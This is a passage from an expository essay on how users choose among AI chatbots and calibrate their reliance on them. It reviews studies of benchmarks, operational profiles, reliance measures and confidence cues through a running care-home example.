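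Popularity also affects what people hear from their friends. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT at least sometimes, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. If people recommend what they use, someone who asks friends which model to use will hear about ChatGPT most often, whichever model is best.

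People sometimes use a model without really choosing it. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of AI users with Android phones use Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones, and attributes the gap to default placement more than to active preference. Gemini's accuracy does not depend on which phone a person has.

The reasons people give for adopting an assistant vary by brand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly from technology forums, in late 2025. ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest as a reason for adopting it, and DeepSeek's users rated word of mouth highest. Claude's users rated suitability for their work highest, with answer quality a close second. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another tool rated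 it at 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people become attached to the first tool they try. The two groups may also have differed to begin with, but both were rating the same model, so satisfaction that varies this much is a poor guide to accuracy.

Price also matters, but it is hard to say how people weigh it against accuracy. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25% price rise, fewer than half said they would keep their plan. In an experiment by Zou, people named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices between imaginary subscriptions, but the subscriptions differed only in price, privacy and advertising, not in accuracy.

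Surveys about brands also miss that the service, not the user, may choose which model answers. An AI service may automatically send easy questions to a quick model and hard ones to a slower model. If Nadia tested such a service on common questions, she may have tested only the quick model. Her question about the two medicines could then go to a model she has never tried, which might be better or worse.

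### What a leaderboard rank is worth

A user who can't test models could consult a public leaderboard. Some leaderboards rank models by their scores on fixed questions. Chatbot Arena, which Awan and colleagues describe, shows people two anonymous answers and ranks models by which answers people prefer. This method works well for judging tone or clarity, but on a question about two rare medicines, most voters would be no better than Nadia at telling which answer is true.

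Scores on fixed questions avoid that problem, but two other problems can inflate them. One is *contamination*, where a model has seen the test questions in training. If a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorized the answers to a fifth of a test, it will score 76% on that test. The other is selective reporting. If a developer tests ten versions of a model on 1,000 questions, each version with a true accuracy of 80%, and publishes only the best result, luck alone will typically raise the published score to about 82%. That two-point increase is larger than the one-point gap between the two leaders on Artificial Analysis's overall score in October 2026.

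Even a fairly obtained test score may be weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person. When a student passes an exam, we infer that she understands the subject, because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways and exam writers know what to check. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can answer the same key questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept in ways no person would. Its tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases found high rates of such misunderstanding, even in models that did well on ordinary benchmarks.

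Finally, a rank depends on the mix of questions behind it. Compare Nadia's model with an invented rival:

| | Common subjects | Tax | Rare drug interactions | Nadia's mix | The pharmacist's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's model | 96% | 80% | 40% | 90.8% | 68% |
| Rival | 93% | 80% | 70% | 89.9% | 81.5% |

Nadia's model is slightly better for her and much worse for the hospital pharmacist. It leads by 3 points on common subjects and trails by 30 on drugs, so it is more accurate overall only for people who ask more than ten common questions for every drug question. Nadia asks sixteen, so it is the better choice for her overall, but it is still the worse one for her question about the two medicines. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that what matters to a user is a model's reliability at the task she faces.

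### Reliability for a particular user

Better benchmarks would fix some of these problems. But Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a more basic one would remain, because a benchmark score doesn't estimate how often a model will fail the person using it.

The argument comes from software engineering, where people test programs for two purposes. They look for faults by trying difficult or suspicious cases, but to decide whether a program is fit for use, they need evidence about the cases its users will meet. Many benchmarks consist of hard questions, so they are closer to tests for finding faults.

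The number of faults someone finds this way can be a poor guide to reliability. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

Engineers therefore weight each failure by how often users run into it. They call the list of things users ask of a program, with the probability of each, its *operational profile*. In a simple case,

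probability of failure = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next request is *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. When we group Nadia's questions by subject, *F* becomes the error rate on each subject, and the sum is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.092. The profile can matter enormously. Zhao cites two sets of reading questions on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% and 55.2%. Someone who asks nine questions of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind would find it 87% reliable. With the proportions reversed, it would be 59% reliable.

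Someone who wanted to measure a model's reliability for herself would have to settle several things:

- what counts as a failure, and how serious each kind is
- how often she asks each kind of question, and in what words
- who will mark the answers, and how often the marker is wrong
- whether the results are independent, since 50 questions in one conversation may tell her less than 50 separate ones
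- which version of the service she is testing, and what changes would make her start again

A model can answer the same question differently when the wording or format changes. In a study that Zhao cites, changing only the prompt's format shifted the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, an old model, by up to 76 percentage points.

She would also need to allow for chance. In Zhao's example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure. The estimated rate in tests is 1.8%, but the upper limit of the estimate is 2.9%, so the company shouldn't accept the model yet. Even a model that never failed would need 119 independent test conversations to meet this standard.

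That is a lot to ask of a care home manager, but Nadia could do a rougher version. She could keep a log of her questions and have experts mark 60 of the answers. A random 60 would include only about three on drugs, whereas taking 20 from each subject would give her 20. If she then weighted the results by how often each subject comes up, her estimate of overall accuracy would be almost as precise as with the random sample (a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, against 3.7).

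Zhao presents all this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated the whole method. The method also doesn't settle the dispute between the selection view and the topic-accuracy view, since supporters of both could use it.

### The questions people bring to a model

Choosing a different language model can also change the operational profile, the mix of questions people ask, because people decide what to ask a model partly by how good they think it is. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) prove in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a better model can therefore do worse in use.

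Write *t*(*x*, *f*) = 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h*(*x* | *f*) for the share of the questions people put to *f* that are *x*. Then the model's accuracy in use is

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*).

Suppose model *A* correctly answers every question that model *B* does, and perhaps more. If both get the same questions in the same proportions, *A* must do at least as well as *B*. But *B* can score higher if people ask the two models different questions. Suppose *A* gets some question *z* wrong and *B* gets some question *z*′ right. If people ask *A* only *z* and *B* only *z*′, then *A* scores 0 and *B* scores 1. This proves that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, but it doesn't show that reversals are common, because the questions were chosen to produce one.

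Vafa and colleagues also give a more natural example. Model *B* can do only arithmetic. Model *A* can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that *B* is good only for arithmetic, but she sees *A* do multivariable calculus and wrongly concludes that it can do all of mathematics.

Suppose she has ten questions of each kind. She gives *B* the ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She gives *A* all thirty, and it gets 20 right, or 67%. So *A*, the better model, is less accurate in use but gives her twice as many correct answers. If a false belief is *k* times as bad as a true one is good, she scores 10 points with *B* and 20 − 10*k* with *A*. She is better off with *A* when *k* is below 1 and with *B* when it is above 1. A reliabilist who looks only at the share of true beliefs has to prefer *B*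 in either case.

Nadia could have been in a similar position if she had chosen a model that was worse on every subject, with an accuracy of 94% on common subjects, 50% on tax and 30% on drugs. After a few absurd answers about tax, she might have decided to take all specialist questions to professionals and use the model only for common subjects. The beliefs she took from it would then be true 94% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the better model. This is awkward for the selection view, because a worse choice of model would have led her to a more reliable method of forming beliefs.

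How often this happens depends on what people infer from the answers they see. Vafa and colleagues call this inference the *human generalization function*, which takes a question and a model's answer and returns a person's belief about whether the model would answer another question correctly. They collected 18,972 judgments covering 79 tasks from the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

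For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy wouldn't change what they expect of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and collected more judgments on those. BERT predicted whether a belief would change with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalize in fairly regular ways, and BERT's predictions suggest that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

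People often use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will get another right, and this can mislead them. For example, Llama-2-70B worked out an economic quantity correctly, which made people more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In a small side study on chemistry and logic questions, people's confidence predicted other people's accuracy better than it predicted language models' accuracy.

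Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well their right and wrong answers matched BERT's estimates of what people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable model, scored highest, with 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for medical advice, GPT-4 scored lowest, but its 0.379 was close to the 0.392 of the best model, Alpaca 7B. The comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, a small number for such a narrow gap, and it relied on predicted beliefs rather than on people deciding what to ask. The proof doesn't depend on how these models behave, but the claim that stronger models mislead people more needs better evidence, preferably from current models.

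### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. Their experiment used 414 mathematics problems on which GPT-3.5's accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

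In another of their experiments, people repeatedly gave problems to either a human or an AI and learned whether the answer was right. Humans were right on 78% of the problems that were easy for people and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of each kind. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a chatty, human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

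The participants who chose the AI for everything had correctly learned that it was better overall. With ten problems of each kind, they could expect 13.2 correct answers from the AI and 10.1 from humans, but they could have expected 14.4 by using the better source for each kind. This shows the selection view's weakness on a small scale. They still chose the AI for everything after 60 rounds of feedback, far more than most users get.

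The evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Whether the failures were on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice. If that is right, people may cope quite well with an uneven model when they can see where it fails.

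People often have to judge an AI on one task from their experience with it on others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people who used one simulated assistant, whose accuracy varied by task, for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When people finished one task 10 points more confident in the assistant, they started the next 3 to 4 points more confident.

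Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a model that is good at one task is often good at others, so carrying over some confidence is reasonable. The bigger problem is that once the new task began, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule. If the results of a few answers should have lowered someone's confidence from 90% to 70%, it would typically have fallen only to about 80%.

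Those participants at least learned whether each answer was right. Nadia often finds out when the model is wrong about a common subject, but she may never find out whether it was right about two medicines. Her confidence in its drug answers could therefore stay close to the level she formed from its answers on common subjects.

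## How studies measure appropriate reliance

Suppose a researcher asks Nadia how much she trusts her model, and she rates it six out of seven. The rating measures her attitude, not how often she adopts the model's answers. Even a full list of the answers she adopted wouldn't show whether she chose the right ones.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, reliance and appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. *Trust* is an attitude toward a system, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. *Reliance* is behavior, such as accepting or rejecting a piece of advice. *Appropriate reliance*, which they define following Schemmer and colleagues (2023), is people's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice "and to act upon that discrimination".

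People's trust in an AI is a fairly weak predictor of how much they rely on it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants' trust in the AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it (a correlation of 0.425). Even that figure should be treated with caution, because the correlation was negative within each of the groups the paper reports separately. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily anyway. The paper's explanation is that social factors affect whom students turn to for help, regardless of how competent they think the source is.

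### Three views of the same decision

In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and may then change their own. Researchers label the possible outcomes in three ways.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
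| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |

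(The table omits the strange cases in which someone agrees with the AI and then changes to a different answer.)

Ten of the 22 studies use the *traditional view*, which ignores the person's first answer. On this view, reliance is appropriate if the person ends up agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Another ten use the *appropriateness view*, which scores only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the two already agreed. The remaining two studies use the *dominance view*, which judges reliance by whether the AI's influence on the final decision was good or bad.

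The two views can give very different results for the same person. Suppose Nadia answers her 800 common questions herself, gets 85% of them right, and never looks at the model's answers. If the questions are yes-or-no and the two err independently, she will agree with 85% of the model's correct answers and disagree with 85% of its wrong ones. On the traditional view, she counts as a fairly good user of AI. On the appropriateness view, she scores 0% for accepting corrections, because she took none of the roughly 115 the model could have given her, and 100% for keeping her own correct answers, because she kept all 27 or so that only she had right. This second pair of scores is much more informative about someone who isn't using the model.

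### Switching, and switching correctly

The simplest measure of reliance is the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It measures how much people rely on the AI, but not how well. The appropriateness view therefore divides the disagreements into two groups:

- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched
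- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where she was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer

One score can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples switched correctly more often than people shown explanations based on features of the case, but they were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people shown no explanation.

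Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time and its correct advice 66% of the time. The 80% figure is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment than it would seem alone. These averages imply that people decided correctly in about 52% of the disagreements. If they had always accepted the AI's advice, they would have been correct in about 62%.

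*Signal detection theory* separates the ability to spot wrong advice from a general tendency to reject advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a person rejects and *F* the share of correct answers that she rejects. Then

sensitivity: *d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

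where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a sensitivity of 0. A negative criterion means that she tends to reject answers, and a positive one means that she tends to accept them. Berger and colleagues' averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43, which is low, and a criterion of about −0.63, which is suspicious. Their own model leads to the same diagnosis, that people discriminate poorly and also rely too little.

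Their remedy is to have a person and the AI answer separately, so that nobody has to judge advice. If the two disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but each disagreement takes up a second person's time.

The best criterion depends on how often the source is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer are equally bad, a user should reject it when the warning signs she sees are more typical of wrong answers than of correct ones by a factor of at least

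P(answer correct) / P(answer wrong).

For Nadia's common subjects this factor is 0.96/0.04 = 24, so she should need strong signs of error before she rejects an answer. For rare drug interactions it is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, so she should reject an answer unless something about it suggests it is correct. If she is equally suspicious of every topic, she will be too trusting on some or too suspicious on others.

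### How much to rely, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

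Guo and colleagues resolve this by defining the *reliance level* as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare four scores:

- *R*₀, the *baseline*: the better of always following the AI and never following it
- *R*, the *benchmark*: the score of an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the available information to decide whose answer to choose each time
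- *R*ₘ: the score of an ideal user who must have the same reliance level as the real one
- *B*: the real user's score

The ideal user's reliance level is the appropriate one. The real user's shortfall, *R* − *B*, has two parts. *Reliance loss*, *R* − *R*ₘ, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss*, *R*ₘ − *B*, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by *R* − *R*₀, the most anyone could gain by deciding case by case whether to follow the AI.

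For example, suppose Nadia answers the 800 common questions and the 50 drug questions before seeing the model's answers. She guesses on the drug questions and has no pharmacist to ask. She and the model disagree on about 142 common questions, where the model is usually right, and on 25 drug questions, where she is right 15 times. If a question's subject is the only useful clue to who is right, an ideal user follows the model on common questions and keeps her own answers on drug questions, which gives a reliance level of 85%. The table gives the losses as numbers of answers.

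| User | Reliance level | Correct answers out of 850 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model on common subjects only | 85% | 793 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the model | 100% | 788 | 5 | 0 |
| Follows the model in a random 85% of disagreements | 85% | 776 | 0 | 17 |

The user who follows the model at random relies on it exactly the right amount, but she does worse than the user who always follows it.

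Guo and colleagues found something similar in data from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed it. That experiment was therefore poorly suited to measuring the benefits of combining human and AI judgment.

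The benchmark is weak when every question in an experiment is different, because an ideal user with perfect knowledge of the data then knows which answer to each question was right. The same weakness defeated Beebe's theory of process types in the debate over the generality problem. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting benchmark as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar questions, choosing the number of groups partly by how well the results carry over to data they held back. They reached the same conclusions with both limits. But the discrimination loss a study finds can still depend on how finely the researchers group the questions.

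### Which measure fits which view

Nobody designed these measures to test theories of justification, so matching them to the three views is an inference.

Comparing people's overall reliance on an AI with its overall accuracy tests how well they choose a source, which is what matters on the selection view. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, in which people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that was right every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured whether the assistant persuaded them on a final question. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people didn't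 learn which assistant was better.

Scoring each answer separately tests discrimination. Jones and colleagues also tested this by comparing how persuasive assistants were when arguing for true and false claims. They found limited evidence that true claims were more persuasive, and only among people who were already very confident in their own answer.

But none of the three views requires discrimination, since all of them allow a justified belief to be false. Suppose Nadia disagrees with the model about a rare drug interaction, keeps her own answer until she can ring the pharmacist, and then learns that the model was right. A case-by-case score counts this as under-reliance. A supporter of the topic-accuracy view would say she was right to wait, because the model is usually wrong about such questions.

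To test the topic-accuracy view's standard, researchers would have to compare how much people rely on the AI for each topic with how accurate it is on that topic. The study by Biswas and colleagues, whose assistant was better at some tasks than others, comes close to this. Guo and colleagues' ideal user is closest to the evidence view, because she makes the best use of the information she has. Unlike Nadia, however, she also knows how often she and the AI are right in each kind of case.

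### What people think models know

Researchers can also ask people directly how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 Americans and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o). These models, from 2022 to 2024, are long out of date, so the results are better evidence about how people read answers than about how good models are now.

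GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from ten MMLU subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and picked questions ranging from low to high confidence. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

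With the models' ordinary explanations, people were much worse calibrated than the models, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. There was also a *discrimination gap*, shown here in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | The model's internal confidence | People's confidence in its answers |
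|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities contained useful information about which were right. Self-rated knowledge of the topic made little difference. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their knowledge above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the study found no good evidence of a real difference.

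A second experiment varied how sure the model said it was and how long its explanations were. Explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and were long, short or gave no reasons. People were more confident when the wording was surer, as they should be if the wording is informative. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and how sure the model was.

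Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings people gave when the two matched. Both gaps narrowed considerably.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The better wording helped people notice doubtful answers, but they had no better answers to replace them with. The experiment made them pick an answer, so it couldn't measure the main benefit a warning would have for Nadia, who can suspend judgment and ask a pharmacist.

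### Following more without judging better

A newer experiment shows how people can become more accurate without getting better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 12 of them, according to three car experts.

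One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw the verdicts it gave when it had only the photographs or only the technical details, with an explanation for each verdict. (Two more groups saw either the separate verdicts or an explanation, but not both.) If *x* is the share of correct advice that people follow and *y* is the share of wrong advice that they override, their accuracy is

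0.75*x* + 0.25*y*.

For the group that saw only the overall verdict, this is 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%. For the group that saw everything, it is 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%.

| | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |
| Always following (hypothetical) | 100% | 0% | 75% |

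The extra information raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but mostly because people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, sensitivity hardly changed (from about 0.31 to 0.38), while the criterion shifted toward accepting advice (from 0.31 to 0.56). Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the model.

Much of the change depended on people seeing that the verdict based on photographs agreed with the one based on technical details, as it did for half the cars. This agreement was no evidence that the overall advice was correct, because the researchers had made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. But when people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%).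 Seeing the verdicts disagree made almost no difference. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not like two independent opinions.

These results give some support to the selection view, since participants would have been more accurate if they had simply deferred to a good source instead of trying to judge its advice. But the benefit of deferring more depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose people reacted the same way to a model that was right 40% of the time, like Nadia's on rare drug interactions. The extra information would lower their accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%. With these rates, the information helps only if the model is right more than about 47% of the time. An interface that makes people more accurate on average could therefore make them less accurate on a model's weak topics.

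Participants in the study saw the advice at the same time as the car, so nobody knows what they would have answered without it, and the switch fraction can't be calculated. Some of those who "followed" the advice would have given the same answer anyway. Random assignment to groups still supports the conclusion that the extra information made people agree with the model more.

### Is this trust or reliance?

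Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that this kind of research suits only a narrow class of decisions. Nearly all these measures require someone to know the correct answer. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a trail as a storm approaches, and an AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She relied on correct advice, but the length of the path was only one of the things that mattered. Benk and Sokol say that Guo and colleagues' framework works well only when the decision problem is already settled, with known goals and options.

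This problem is less serious for Nadia's question. A pharmacist can usually look up whether two medicines are safe together, but may not be able to look up what to do for a resident who needs both.

They also object that researchers conflate calibrated trust with appropriate reliance. Trust is calibrated if it matches how trustworthy the system is, and on the account they cite, trust is appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Appropriate reliance means relying on the right answers, but researchers measure it in largely the same way as trust, by counting how often people follow the AI.

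Nadia's brother chose the model for its logo. If he follows it on exactly the same questions as Nadia does, they will get the same score on every measure based on behavior. But if the model had been much worse, Nadia would probably have chosen another one, while he would have chosen it anyway.

Experiments can partly meet this objection by varying the AI's accuracy at random. Jones and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so when they gave people feedback, the difference between 67% and 21% must have been due to the assistants' records. But this shows only that accuracy affected people's behavior. They might have followed the better assistant while still distrusting it, as the interviewed students did with AI, so a study of trust has to measure trust separately from behavior.

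When accuracy doesn't vary, a count of followed answers is even harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues' participants followed the model on 65% of cars when they saw only its overall verdict and on 74% when they saw everything. The model was right 75% of the time in both groups. These totals alone could suggest that the second group's trust was almost perfectly calibrated, but that group overrode fewer of the model's mistakes.

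## What users go by when they judge an answer

When Nadia reads that her two medicines are safe together, she may also notice how sure the answer sounds, whether it comes with a confidence figure or links, and whether it fits what she already knows. On the evidence view, cues like these can help justify her belief, but only if they appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds without the cue × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

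Nadia's model gets 40% of drug questions right, so without any cue, the odds that an answer is right are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Suppose the model sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A sure tone then raises the chance that the answer is right from 40% to about 43%. To raise that chance to 90%, she would need a cue 13.5 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones.

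Like most users, Nadia doesn't know any of these figures. But experiments can show which cues people respond to and whether responding to them helps.

### Confident wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I.*, used a trivia game to study how an AI agent's wording affects people's reliance on it. Players saw a question and the first few words of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "It could be", but not the answer itself. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points. In one experiment, 50 people played with five agents, each answering questions on a different subject. The table shows how often they relied on the agents.

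| Subject | Sure wording | Moderately sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 59.8% | 12.0% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

Averaged over the subjects, reliance was 77 percentage points higher with sure wording than with unsure wording. At the same level of confidence, the largest gap between two subjects was about 10 points. The game probably exaggerates the effect of wording, because players had almost nothing else to go by. But according to Zhou and colleagues, people also rarely override answers with neither kind of wording. Yona and colleagues found that current models usually use sure wording even when their confidence is low, so the wording people respond to so strongly often accompanies wrong answers too.

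The effect of a phrase also depends on how confident the model usually sounds. In another experiment, one agent gave sure and moderately sure answers, and a second gave moderately sure and unsure ones. Players relied on 52.4% of the first agent's moderately sure answers and 57.4% of the second's, although they rated the first agent as more competent. Relying less on the first agent's moderately sure answers is reasonable if "I'm pretty sure" signals unusual doubt in a model that normally sounds certain. But Nadia then has to know how confident a model usually sounds before she can tell how much doubt its hedges signal.

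Zhou and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the mathematical answers because they think of machines as good calculators. The researchers found this ironic because the chat models of the time weren't really calculating. The assumption may be more useful now, since leading models do much better on very hard reasoning questions than on very hard knowledge questions. But someone who has trusted AI with mathematics since 2024 without ever checking has no better evidence for that trust than she had then, even though the models have improved.

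Wang and Hu tried to reproduce the table with language models playing the users (*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, October 2026). They tested seven open models, none of them a leading one. One never relied on an answer, and another relied on 83% of the mathematics answers with unsure wording, compared with 14.6% for people. Mistral Small came closest to the human figures, but it was off by 22.5 points on average, and by 8.3 points on the differences between subjects. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would have been off by only 4.6 points on those differences, and Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would have been off by 3.5.

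These failures are a good reason not to replace human participants with simulated ones, but they aren't evidence against the original results. Wang and Hu's analysis of the human figures matters more. They estimate that only eight of the 30 differences between subjects are clearly larger than chance would produce, and all eight are between a mathematical subject and philosophy, religion or law. The subjects also had different questions, which could explain some of the gap. So there is modest evidence that people treat mathematics differently, but hardly any that they distinguish between the other subjects.

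### Displayed confidence

A chatbot can also show its confidence separately from the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure medicine. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or nothing. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as a starting dose of labetalol that was five times too high.

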